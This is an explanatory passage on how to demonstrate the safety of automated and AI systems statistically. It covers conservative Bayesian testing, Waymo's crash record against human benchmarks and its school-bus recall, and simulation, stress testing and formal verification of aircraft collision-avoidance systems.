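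Testing for less serious events takes far fewer miles because they are more common. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a self-driving car matches that rate. But a car could avoid most minor collisions and still be prone to a rare, deadly kind of mistake, so a low injury rate is only indirect evidence about deaths.

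Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering, objected on a mailing list that a fleet of 100 cars was an arbitrary choice. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day on 250 days a year, in 14 years they would cover the 8.8 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock say are needed to measure a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the question was what a company can show *before* a regulator permits mass use. Strigini is right about the purpose of the calculation. A large commercial fleet such as Waymo's can collect the miles, but only by carrying its first passengers before that evidence exists.

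### Adding what engineers already know

The rule of three uses only the test record. Strigini considers this unrealistic, because nobody would develop a car without precautions that give some confidence in its safety before it operates. Bayesian statistics includes this confidence in the calculation. The assessor first assigns a probability to each possible failure rate (together called the *prior*), then updates these probabilities with the test results. This gives a direct statement about the failure rate, such as "there is a 95% probability that the AI misses at most two demands in 1,000".

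A complete prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody has evidence for that much detail. If the test produces few or no failures, details that the assessor more or less invented can determine the result. *Conservative Bayesian inference* is designed to avoid this. The assessor states only a few beliefs that evidence can support, considers every prior consistent with them, and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

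Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked out what this means when the main belief is a stated level of confidence that the system meets an engineering goal. The goal has to be stricter than the claim the assessor wants to make. Suppose the plant's owner wants 95% confidence that the shutdown AI misses at most two demands in 1,000. Before the test, the engineers are 90% confident that it meets a goal ten times stricter, two misses in 10,000. The calculation is easiest to follow with a large group of AIs:

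1. Imagine 1,000 AIs about which the engineers are equally confident. If they are right, 900 meet the goal and 100 do not.
2. Assume that the 900 only just meet it, so each misses two demands in 10,000. Assume that the other 100 miss slightly more than two in 1,000, which makes them unacceptable but as hard as possible to detect.
3. Test every AI on 415 demands. About 828 of the 900 and 44 of the 100 get through without a miss.
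4. Of these 872 AIs, 828 are good, which is 95%.

The owner therefore needs 415 clean demands, instead of 1,500. In general, if C is the confidence before the test, g the goal and L the limit in the claim, then:

*confidence after n clean demands = C(1 − g)ⁿ / [C(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − C)(1 − L)ⁿ]*

The length of the test depends heavily on C:

| Confidence before the test that the AI meets the goal | Clean demands needed |
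|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 90% | 415 |
| 80% | 865 |
| 50% | 1,634 |
| 10% | 2,854 |

An owner who starts with 95% confidence needs no test, so an unjustified prior could hide a lack of test evidence. If the owner starts with less than about 56% confidence, the conservative method requires a longer test than the rule of three does.

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for driverless cars. In their example, a company aims to make its cars 100 times safer than human drivers but wants to claim only that they are as safe. If the company is 90% confident before testing that it has met its goal, it needs 69 million miles without a death to support the claim, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. If it is 10% confident, it needs 476 million miles.

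The plant's owner can't claim a rate below two misses in 10,000, however many tests the AI passes without a failure, because the engineers have given no reason to believe that the AI is better than its goal. A failure during the test also greatly increases the amount of testing needed. The worst prior is then one in which the good systems are almost perfect, so even one failure is strong evidence that this system isn't one of them. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a company whose cars have killed one person needs 3.88 billion miles to support its claim, while an ordinary Bayesian analysis that treats all failure rates as equally likely at the start would require 1.15 billion.

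A more pessimistic assumption can make an assessment less conservative. If the assessor assumed that the 100 bad AIs missed *every* demand, one clean demand would rule them all out and leave the assessor certain that the AI was good. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, emphasise that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim and particular observations. An owner who wants to predict that the AI will handle the next 1,000 demands without a miss needs a different conservative prior from one who wants to put an upper bound on its failure rate.

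### What has to be believed before testing starts

The 415-demand test is shorter only because the engineers were 90% confident in a goal ten times stricter than the claim. They need a good reason for that confidence from a source other than the test.

One possible source is their record with earlier systems. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for someone who starts with no opinion about a development method. If all n previous projects succeeded, the probability that the next one will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so eight successes out of eight justify 90% confidence. But "success" means that each earlier AI missed no more than two demands in 10,000, and by the rule of three it takes about 15,000 clean demands to show that for one AI. The engineers would need a record of 120,000 clean demands to avoid running about 1,100 more. That could still be worthwhile if the earlier systems had already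 handled those demands in ordinary use, but the new AI would have to resemble them closely, and there is no agreed measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

Engineers can also gain confidence from the design. Zhao and colleagues suggest that confidence in a driverless car could come from a simple safety subsystem that stops the car and uses no machine learning, so that engineers can verify it by established methods. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) note that assessors of machine-learned components have to rely on methods such as random testing and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make the system fail), which give "very low confidence". If they are right, 90% confidence in the shutdown AI would be hard to justify without a simpler system as a backup.

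Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to report how safe a system is separately from how confident they are in that judgement. This is useful when testing finds no failures, because a very low claimed failure rate may rest almost entirely on what the assessor believed beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini describe an assessor who wants to conclude that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only 1,000 hours. Even if the program never fails during the test, the assessor can reach that conclusion only by essentially believing it before the test begins.

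### How the assumptions fail

All these calculations assume that the test demands come from the same mix as real ones. Suppose 5% of the plant's real demands occur during start-up, when pressure rises unusually fast, and the AI misses one in ten of these but no others. It misses five demands in 1,000 overall, well above the limit. The AI will pass a test of any length if the simulator covers only normal running, but if start-up cases appear in the right proportion, its chance of getting through 1,500 demands without a miss is less than one in 1,000. Getting the proportions right is hardest for a new system, because nobody has yet recorded the demands it will face.

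Trials also have to be independent. Misses clustered in Borg and colleagues' tests, so ten images of one pedestrian provided much less evidence than single images of ten pedestrians. If a tester runs 150 situations ten times each with trivial changes, and the AI responds identically to every version of a situation, the 1,500 runs count as only 150 demands, and the upper bound is 2% rather than 0.2%. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can significantly affect conservative results.

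*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who doubts that one mile of driving is independent of the next. In its driverless-car example, seeing some failures can, surprisingly, eventually let the assessor become almost certain that the car meets the required failure rate. A possible explanation is that a long run of successes might mean the car is reliable, or only that each success made the next one more likely. A failure followed by a return to normal driving is evidence against the second possibility. However, with more failures, the car has to drive further before the assessor reaches a given level of confidence.

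The third assumption is that the system stays the same. A repair after a failure produces a different system, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can make it worse by any amount. Repeated attempts also weaken the test. If a developer tests ten versions that each fall just short of the requirement, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

A change of surroundings can matter as much as a change of software. Zhao and colleagues imagine a car that has driven 69 million clean miles in one city, enough to support the company's safety claim there. To make the same claim in a second city, the company needs about 19 million more clean miles if it is 99% confident that the car will be at least as safe there. If it is 80% confident, it needs about 170 million. This is more than it needed in the first city because the engineers' strong belief that the car would meet the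 safety goal applied only to that city. The same calculation applies to a major software update.

Strigini accepts that such assumptions are normally wrong for cars. They are still useful for rejecting a claim, because evidence that is too weak even if nothing changes can't support the claim under changing conditions.

Finally, a test counts only the failures that are detected. If the plant's checking program detects only half of the AI's misses, a run of 1,500 demands with no detected misses supports a limit of four misses in 1,000, not two. If the checker and the AI rely on the same faulty model of the column, the run may support no limit. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, which made doubts about the test equipment and the checker more important. If an assessor is 95% confident that the equipment is sound, and would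 be 95% confident in the result if it were, their overall confidence may be only 90%.

Failures can be even harder to see outside a simulator. A wrongly renewed prescription may do no visible harm for weeks, and security software that misses an attack may raise no alert, so the day is recorded as uneventful.

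## Comparing an AI's record with human performance: driverless cars

A driverless fleet in service builds up a record on streets where people also drive. Evaluators can compare that record with a *human benchmark*, the failure rate of people doing the same task under the same conditions. Waymo has published far more driverless miles than any other company. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports the following results, which include every crash regardless of who caused it:

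| Outcome of the crash | Waymo's crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The crash counts are approximate, and follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo gives.

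### Building the benchmark

Raw crash totals for automated cars and human drivers are not comparable because the reporting rules differ. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report crashes of automated cars, and until June 2025 they had to include almost any contact that caused damage. Human drivers usually have to report a crash only if someone is hurt or the damage exceeds a threshold, often $1,000. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Waymo therefore compares only outcomes that both sets of records cover fairly well, such as injuries and airbag deployments.

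The two crash rates also have to use the same unit. A fleet operator counts each of its own cars that crashes, whereas national statistics often count crashes, which involve about 1.8 vehicles on average. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a fleet's crashed cars with the national crash rate would make a fleet that was as safe as human drivers look almost 80% more dangerous.

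The next step is to correct for crashes that people never report. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to the police, which would make the true rate about 1.47 times the recorded one (1 divided by 0.68). Waymo applies this correction to its any-injury benchmark but not to the other two. Without it, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's advantage from 82% to 74%. The correction relies on a national estimate that may not fit these cities, but Waymo has fewer injury crashes than the benchmark even without it.

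Finally, the benchmark has to reflect where the cars drive. Suppose people have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and one in the suburbs, and drive equally far in each, so they average 3.5. If a robotaxi fleet drives 80% of its miles downtown, the fair benchmark is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5. Waymo makes this adjustment for small areas within each city, using data on human drivers from the same counties and leaving out freeways.

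In San Francisco, the choice of area matters more than the correction for unreported crashes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), used the wider urban area, which includes Oakland, and found 1.27 injury crashes per million miles of human driving. Waymo's benchmark for the city is 6.71, or about 4.6 before the correction. Some of this gap may come from different years and methods. If we apply the same correction to the IIHS figure and use it as the benchmark, Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco is 64% below the human rate instead of 90%. Waymo's benchmark is probably a better match for the streets its cars use, but a large part of its lead in the city depends on the choice of area.

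The adjustment doesn't account for time of day. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but the human mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't compare its night driving with people's.

### From three crashes to an interval

Three crashes is a small number, and luck could have made it smaller or larger. The usual way to allow for this is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. If the true average over this mileage is m crashes, the chance of seeing exactly k is e⁻ᵐmᵏ/k!. The interval follows in four steps:

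1. Find the value of m so high that three or fewer crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time. It is 8.77.
2. Find the value so low that three or more would happen only 2.5% of the time. It is 0.62.
3. Divide both by the 58 crashes expected of human drivers. The results are 0.15 and 0.01.
4. Waymo's rate of serious crashes is therefore between 1% and 15% of the human rate, a reduction of 85% to 99%.

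Uncertainty about the human rate adds little to the overall uncertainty, because people drive billions of miles in these cities. Waymo's March 2026 update, *From the road*, gave a 92% reduction over 170 million miles. The later 95% figure could be a real improvement, but both figures are well inside the interval.

The interval accounts for chance variation but not for counting errors. Waymo counts a crash only if it reported the crash to NHTSA as serious or fatal and the police report also records a serious injury or a death. Human drivers' crashes are counted from the police record alone. Waymo's count would therefore omit a crash that it reported as moderate but the police recorded as serious. Waymo also marks a case as "unknown" if the police report doesn't arrive in time. With so few crashes, each omission matters, but the conclusion is fairly robust, since three more crashes would reduce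 the advantage only to 90%.

Results for single cities are much weaker evidence. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, but its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there, and human drivers would have had about 1.9 serious crashes over that distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none.

### Why the same miles reveal little about deaths

Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 involvements of human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, excluding freeways. At that rate, people would have about six over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo includes deaths in its count of three serious crashes, but does not report them separately because it considers its mileage too low for a meaningful comparison. The result would depend heavily on how many of the three were fatal:

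| Fatal crashes | 95% interval for Waymo's rate, as a share of the human rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 62% |
| 1 | 0.4% to 93% |
| 2 | 4% to 121% |
| 3 | 10% to 147% |

With two fatal crashes, nobody could rule out that the cars kill more often than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles would be enough to rule this out only if there were no deaths. Waymo has almost reached that distance. Over 275 million miles, a fleet with half the human rate of fatal crashes would have only about a one-in-five chance of showing a statistically significant reduction, but a fleet with half the human rate of serious injuries would almost certainly show one.

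Waymo argues that its cars don't speed, drive drunk or get distracted, which are leading causes of fatal crashes. It also used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about fatal crashes caused by people, but a set of human crashes can't include fatal mistakes that only the software would make.

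### Independent checks

Waymo's own employees produced most of the published analysis. The company says that peer-reviewed journals have published its methods and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. Its release notes list past errors, including one download in which eight injury crashes were marked as having no injuries.

Teoh and colleagues offer a more independent test. They started with 1,692 reports that companies filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024, which covered 977 incidents once duplicates were removed. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, involved a car under manual control or were not really crashes. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring any damage to expensive sensors. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo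 cars with no driver.

Those cars had driven about 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06, with an interval from 60% to 75%. The judgement about police reports is subjective, but the researchers counted every "maybe" against Waymo. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 3% higher than for human drivers, but that figure is based on two crashes.

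The study still relies on Waymo for the mileage and crash descriptions, and two of its three authors had worked with Waymo employees on a checklist for such comparisons. A company's wording can affect how a crash is classified. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify the crash descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Jang attributes the errors to the way operators describe their crashes.

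Insurance claims are another source of evidence. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo over 25.3 million miles. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers, and bodily injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with people driving the newest cars, they were 86% and 90% lower. Waymo took part in this study too, but it has less control over what enters the record because claims come from people who say they have suffered a loss.

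### What other operators publish

Nobody can make the same comparison for most of Waymo's competitors, because NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 89 crashes serious enough to report to the police, Cruise had 50 and Zoox had 10. These totals include supervised driving.

Cruise, which General Motors owned, gave California regulators some mileage data. Chen and Shladover (2024) used these data in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* and found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile in San Francisco than Waymo's. Cruise ended driverless operations in October 2023, the month one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. All these comparisons depend on honest reporting, but NHTSA later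 reached a consent order with Cruise for not fully reporting the crash.

Tesla's cars have driven too few driverless miles to compare their record with that of human drivers. 凤凰网科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts Tesla's driverless total at 380,000 miles in late July 2026. Human drivers in the IIHS study would have had one or two police-reported crashes over that distance.

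Jang included every operator by comparing the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate. Between 2021 and 2024, single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turned across another's path each made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. This comparison can't show whether a company's cars crash more or less often overall. For example, if a fleet's rear-end crashes doubled, its share of single-vehicle crashes would fall even though the fleet had become no better at avoiding them.

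### Objections and replies

Waymo's advantage is smallest in rear-end collisions. These account for 88 of its 183 injury crashes, 48% fewer than the 169 expected. For all other injury crashes together, the reduction is about 89%. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, Teoh and colleagues found 13 in which the other vehicle hit the Waymo and two in which the Waymo hit the other vehicle. Waymos were hit at a rate 40% lower than human drivers were, but the interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher, so the difference could be due to chance.

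When a car is hit from behind, the other driver is often at fault, but braking unexpectedly can make such a crash more likely. Waymo points out that its figures include any crash in which someone hits one of its stopped cars, but counting these crashes doesn't show whether smoother driving could prevent them.

Waymo's record also benefits from empty cars, because a robotaxi on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside who can get hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 crashed cars were empty. Jang estimated that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven vehicles in how often crashes cause injuries. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes setting off an airbag are down 82%, the same as injury crashes. This is a good answer, because if empty cars explained most of the drop in injury crashes, the drop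 in airbag crashes would be much smaller.

Waymo leaves freeways out of the crash rates for both its cars and human drivers. Some critics object to this because crash rates are lower on freeways, but it is fairer than comparing Waymo's city driving with a human average that includes freeways. The results therefore don't support any claim about freeway driving, where Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a comparison.

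Waymo's cars can also contact a person for help in unusual situations. The crash figures therefore describe the cars and their human helpers together, and would not apply to the same software without that help. The company says an outside audit found its remote assistance in line with industry practice.

The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo defends this by saying that it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Waymo would probably compare well with careful drivers too. If the average driver crashes 1.9 times as often as a careful one, as in the earlier hypothetical case, Waymo's injury crash rate is still about two-thirds below the careful driver's.

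### A systematic fault inside a good average

In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), when a car had stopped or was stopping for a school bus, the software could classify the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car would then drive on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out, when children might be crossing.

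The first known case occurred on September 22. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 in response to media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's engineers identified the cause that month, and the company had updated every affected car by November 17. It filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December. When announcing the recall, Waymo said it had "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers", according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025).

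Waymo's cars can have a good average safety record and still have a fault in how they respond to stopped school buses. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault, so the fault added nothing to the crash figures. Austin's school district had documented 23 violations by January 2026, according to Education Week (2026). Even if one in 20 had injured a child, the total would have risen from 183 injury crashes to about 184, and the reduction would still have been 82%. A better measure would be failure per demand, where each encounter with a stopped school bus counts as one demand. Calculating it requires a count of all such encounters, which crash and mileage data don't provide.

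Pooling old and new software makes such faults even harder to see. Waymo combines all its releases because dividing the miles among them would leave too few for firm conclusions. By the rule of three, a new release would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it beats the human benchmark. Waymo's fleet was driving over 4 million miles a week in March 2026, so the fleet would need about three and a half weeks, during which the public would be exposed to any new fault.

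The violations continued after the update. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also reports that five other vehicles passed the same bus. People make this mistake too, and a comparison of violation rates might favour Waymo. But a company can correct its whole fleet, whereas a ticket affects only one driver, so it is reasonable to expect the company to eliminate a known fault.

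In November 2026, NHTSA opened a second investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the update was adequate. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the work was complete. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*). Opening an investigation does not establish that the update failed. The NTSB is investigating the Austin incidents separately and had not determined their cause when it published its preliminary report in March.

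A crash rate averaged over 271 million miles can't show whether the car was driving carefully enough before the collision with the child in Santa Monica. By Waymo's definitions, the collision counts as one injury crash with a pedestrian, a category in which Waymo reports seven crashes against 93 expected. NHTSA, which opened an investigation, notes that it happened within two blocks of a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A careful driver might have gone more slowly there than the car's 17 mph. To find out, investigators have to reconstruct what the car could detect and what a careful driver would have done. The NTSB's report on this collision is also preliminary.

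Waymo had two more recalls in 2026. In one, NHTSA said the software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. Waymo tightened its weather limits while it worked on a permanent repair. In the other, NHTSA warned that cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed, and Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had a fix. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so it would not have revealed the construction-zone danger, however many miles it covered.

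## Simulation, formal proof and run-time guards: aircraft collision avoidance

Car crashes are common enough for Waymo to compare its record with that of human drivers, but mid-air collisions between jet airliners are far too rare for such a comparison. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the current rate at about one per 650 million flight hours, and the world's jets fly a little over 75 million hours a year. By the rule of three, showing from service records alone that a new collision-avoidance system keeps the rate that low would take about 26 years of worldwide flying without a collision. Engineers therefore rely on simulation, mathematical proof and separate mechanisms that take over when the main system makes a mistake.

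### Two ways to choose a manoeuvre

Large airliners carry a system that detects an impending collision and instructs the pilot to climb, descend or level off. The older system, TCAS II, follows rules that engineers wrote. It assumes that both aircraft will continue in straight lines. If they would pass too close, it calculates what would happen if the pilot climbed or descended, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react. It picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, then the gentlest manoeuvre that gives enough separation.

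Its successor, ACAS X, chooses manoeuvres using a table that a computer calculated in advance. The table gives the expected penalty for each manoeuvre in each situation, and the system picks the manoeuvre with the lowest. Engineers set a large penalty for a collision and smaller ones for alerting the pilot or reversing an earlier instruction. To calculate the table, the computer starts from the moment of collision and works backwards in time, averaging at each step over the ways the other aircraft might move and the pilot might delay. Engineers also choose the model of how aircraft behave, but nobody writes the individual decisions. Checking ACAS X is therefore a little like checking a learned system, because people have to examine it to find out how it behaves.

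ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, normally advises a pilot, who then flies the manoeuvre. On aircraft whose autopilot follows the instruction automatically, the decision is delegated to the system. ACAS Xu, for drones, can also order turns, because many drones climb too slowly to avoid a collision by changing height alone.

### Building an encounter model

Simulating ordinary flights would waste nearly all the computing time, since aircraft seldom come close to each other. Engineers instead use an *encounter model*, a statistical description of how two aircraft move when they are near each other. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) describes how the European air traffic organisation built one from over 12 million flight hours of radar data:

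1. Search the radar data for pairs of aircraft that came close. EUROCONTROL found about 1.6 million, and used the 22,876 most relevant to collisions for its safety model.
2. Remove the effect of any TCAS instruction the pilots received, so that the model describes what would have happened without it.
3. Estimate how often each combination of features occurs. Aircraft at high altitude tend to fly faster, for instance, so drawing altitude and speed separately would produce unrealistic flights.
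4. Draw a starting situation at random, then move both aircraft forward in time using the probabilities from the radar data.
5. Set the horizontal distance at the closest point to less than 500 feet, so that only a difference in height can keep the aircraft apart.

EUROCONTROL simulated 9 million encounters, which could represent about 30 billion flight hours because every simulated pair of aircraft is already on a dangerous course. Running the encounters with different combinations of equipment and pilot behaviour took about three months on cloud computers.

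### Computing the risk ratio

The simulations count *near mid-air collisions*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision, according to Katz and colleagues, but counting them spares engineers from modelling the exact shape of each aircraft. The main result is the *risk ratio*:

*risk ratio = probability of a near-collision with the system / probability without it*

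In EUROCONTROL's encounters, 3,835 near-collisions would have occurred if no aircraft had carried a collision avoidance system. ACAS Xa would have reduced that number to between 142 and 161, a risk ratio of 3.7% to 4.2%, and TCAS II would have reduced it to 188, a ratio of about 4.9%. The lower ratio for ACAS Xa applies when the other aircraft broadcasts its position by radio, as many now do.

A risk ratio combines two kinds of failure. Suppose 100 pairs of aircraft would nearly collide without a system. If the system prevents 97 of these near-collisions but causes one between another pair, the ratio is 4%, with three *unresolved* near-collisions and one *induced* near-collision. Under the European criteria for ACAS Xa, neither kind could increase, so its designers could not accept more induced near-collisions in exchange for fewer unresolved ones.

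The overall ratio also doesn't show that TCAS II did better than ACAS Xa between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft carried a system. EUROCONTROL traced the difference to encounters in which one aircraft follows another in a climb or descent, and ACAS Xa tells a pilot to cross the other aircraft's altitude and level off. Both systems fail so rarely in this group that EUROCONTROL devoted 6.6 million of its 9 million encounters to it.

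In encounters taken directly from radar, ACAS Xa also gave about 60% fewer instructions than TCAS II (638 versus 1,624). This matters for safety because pilots who receive many unnecessary instructions may start to ignore them. But some of the instructions it left out were for aircraft that came very close. ACAS Xa gave no instruction in 13 of 86 such encounters, compared with two for TCAS II. It therefore gave instructions in 85% of them, short of the 95% minimum that the European criteria listed among the requirements "to be absolutely satisfied".

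Working groups from the American and European standards bodies accepted the shortfall because the silent cases had little effect on collision risk in the simulations. EUROCONTROL recommended that Europe accept the system. This was reasonable, since an alert matters only if it helps prevent collisions, and the simulations measured collision risk directly. But waiving a requirement because of simulation results makes the simulation's accuracy more important.

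### Searching for rare failures

Katz and colleagues note that if the probability of a near-collision is one in a billion, plain simulation takes billions of encounters to estimate it. *Importance sampling* reduces that number by simulating dangerous encounters more often than they occur in the sky, then correcting the estimate to account for this.

Suppose a system fails in 1% of encounters in which the other aircraft changes direction at the last moment, and never in any other. These make up one encounter in 10,000, so the overall failure rate is one in a million. Plain simulation would need 50 million encounters to produce about 50 failures. Importance sampling can produce as many with only 10,000:

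1. Include the late change of direction in half of the encounters. Of these 5,000, about 50 end in failure.
2. The late change is now 5,000 times as common as in reality, so count each failure as 1/5,000 of a failure.
3. The total is 50/5,000, or 0.01 failures in 10,000 encounters, which is one in a million.

The method depends on knowing which encounters are dangerous. Suppose the system also fails in one in 100,000 of the encounters that seemed harmless. The true rate is then about 11 in a million. But the test includes only 5,000 of these encounters, and there is a 95% chance that none of them will produce a failure, so the estimated rate will usually be 11 times too low. The *cross-entropy method* reduces the guesswork by running several rounds and using the results of each to choose which encounters to make more common in the next.

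*Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most likely way to make a system fail. A learning program controls everything around the system, such as the other aircraft's movements and the errors in the sensors. It earns a reward for causing a near-collision and loses points for using improbable events, so it learns to cause failures with more probable ones. Engineers can study these failures and repair the system. The method was first used on aircraft collision avoidance and has since been applied to driverless cars and language models. It doesn't give a failure rate, because the program deliberately tries to cause failures, and an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that the system cannot fail.

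### How simulator error limits the result

Simulating more encounters reduces random error, but it doesn't cover kinds of encounter that the model lacks. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted their TCAS. According to EUROCONTROL, the previous European encounter model did not adequately account for such encounters. When a system's risk ratio is very low, a single unforeseen kind of encounter could change the whole assessment.

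EUROCONTROL puts the accuracy of its risk ratios at about 0.1% and considers smaller differences meaningless. When both aircraft carry a system, the ratio is below 0.2% for both ACAS Xa and TCAS II, or about four near-collisions out of 2,280. TCAS II's advantage between 5,000 and 13,500 feet was statistically significant, with over 99% confidence, so simulating more encounters from the same model would probably give the same ranking. But the advantage may still be smaller than the error in the model.

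Different models can also give very different risk ratios. Katz and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that TCAS reduces the risk by a factor of about 62 when both aircraft have it and both pilots respond. That is a risk ratio of 1.6%, at least eight times EUROCONTROL's figure. The two estimates may not include the same errors, but the gap is a good reason to state the encounters and assumptions behind any risk ratio.

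One of those assumptions is that pilots respond like EUROCONTROL's standard pilot, who waits five seconds, then changes course with a fixed acceleration until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute. Real pilots are often slower, and some don't respond at all. In separate simulations where one of the two pilots ignored the instruction, ACAS Xa's risk was up to 47% lower than TCAS II's. This advantage is arguably more important than the one under ideal conditions.

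EUROCONTROL simulated the decision logic over the equivalent of billions of flight hours, but the software that tracks other aircraft was tested on only tens of thousands of hours of flight data. By the rule of three, 30,000 hours without a tracking failure would support an upper limit on the failure rate of only one in 10,000 hours. This is a concern because two recent faults in TCAS II equipment involved tracking or the way the equipment gathers position data, and took more than a year to detect and correct.

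Flight tests help check the simulator. While developing ACAS Xa, engineers flew 279 scripted encounters, far too few to measure a low failure rate, but they used the results to correct the simulation and found several problems with the system itself. A nine-month evaluation in ordinary flying then led to further changes to the tracking and alerts. EUROCONTROL recommends continued monitoring in service, since neither kind of test covers everything that will happen over an aircraft's lifetime.

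### Proving a property for every input in a region

Simulation tests only some inputs and cannot establish what happens for those in between. *Formal verification* of a neural network proves that a stated property holds for every input in a region. Katz and colleagues give the example of a collision-avoidance network that must always advise its own aircraft to climb when both aircraft are flying level and the other is below.

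A tiny network shows how such a proof works. It has one input, x, which can be any number from −1 to 1. One neuron outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Another outputs −x if x is negative and 0 otherwise. The network adds the two outputs, and the task is to prove that the total never exceeds 1:

1. Find the largest value each neuron can produce. It is 1 for both, so the total cannot exceed 2. This is true but doesn't prove the property.
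2. Consider only inputs of zero or more. The second neuron outputs 0, so the total is x, which is at most 1.
3. Consider only negative inputs. The first neuron outputs 0, so the total is −x, which is also at most 1.
4. There are no other inputs, so the property always holds.

Testing a million values of x would not prove this, because infinitely many would remain untested. But each neuron of this kind can double the number of cases. The best-known early examples were experimental networks for ACAS Xu, which engineers had trained to imitate its table while using much less memory. The networks could differ from the table, so the engineers needed a way to check them. Each network had 300 of these neurons, which could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits.

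In 2017 researchers at Stanford University published Reluplex, a program that avoids most of this work by splitting a neuron into two cases only when the proof cannot continue otherwise. It proved several properties of the ACAS Xu networks, found inputs that violated others, and ran out of time on some. The violations were also useful, because each gave engineers an exact input to examine.

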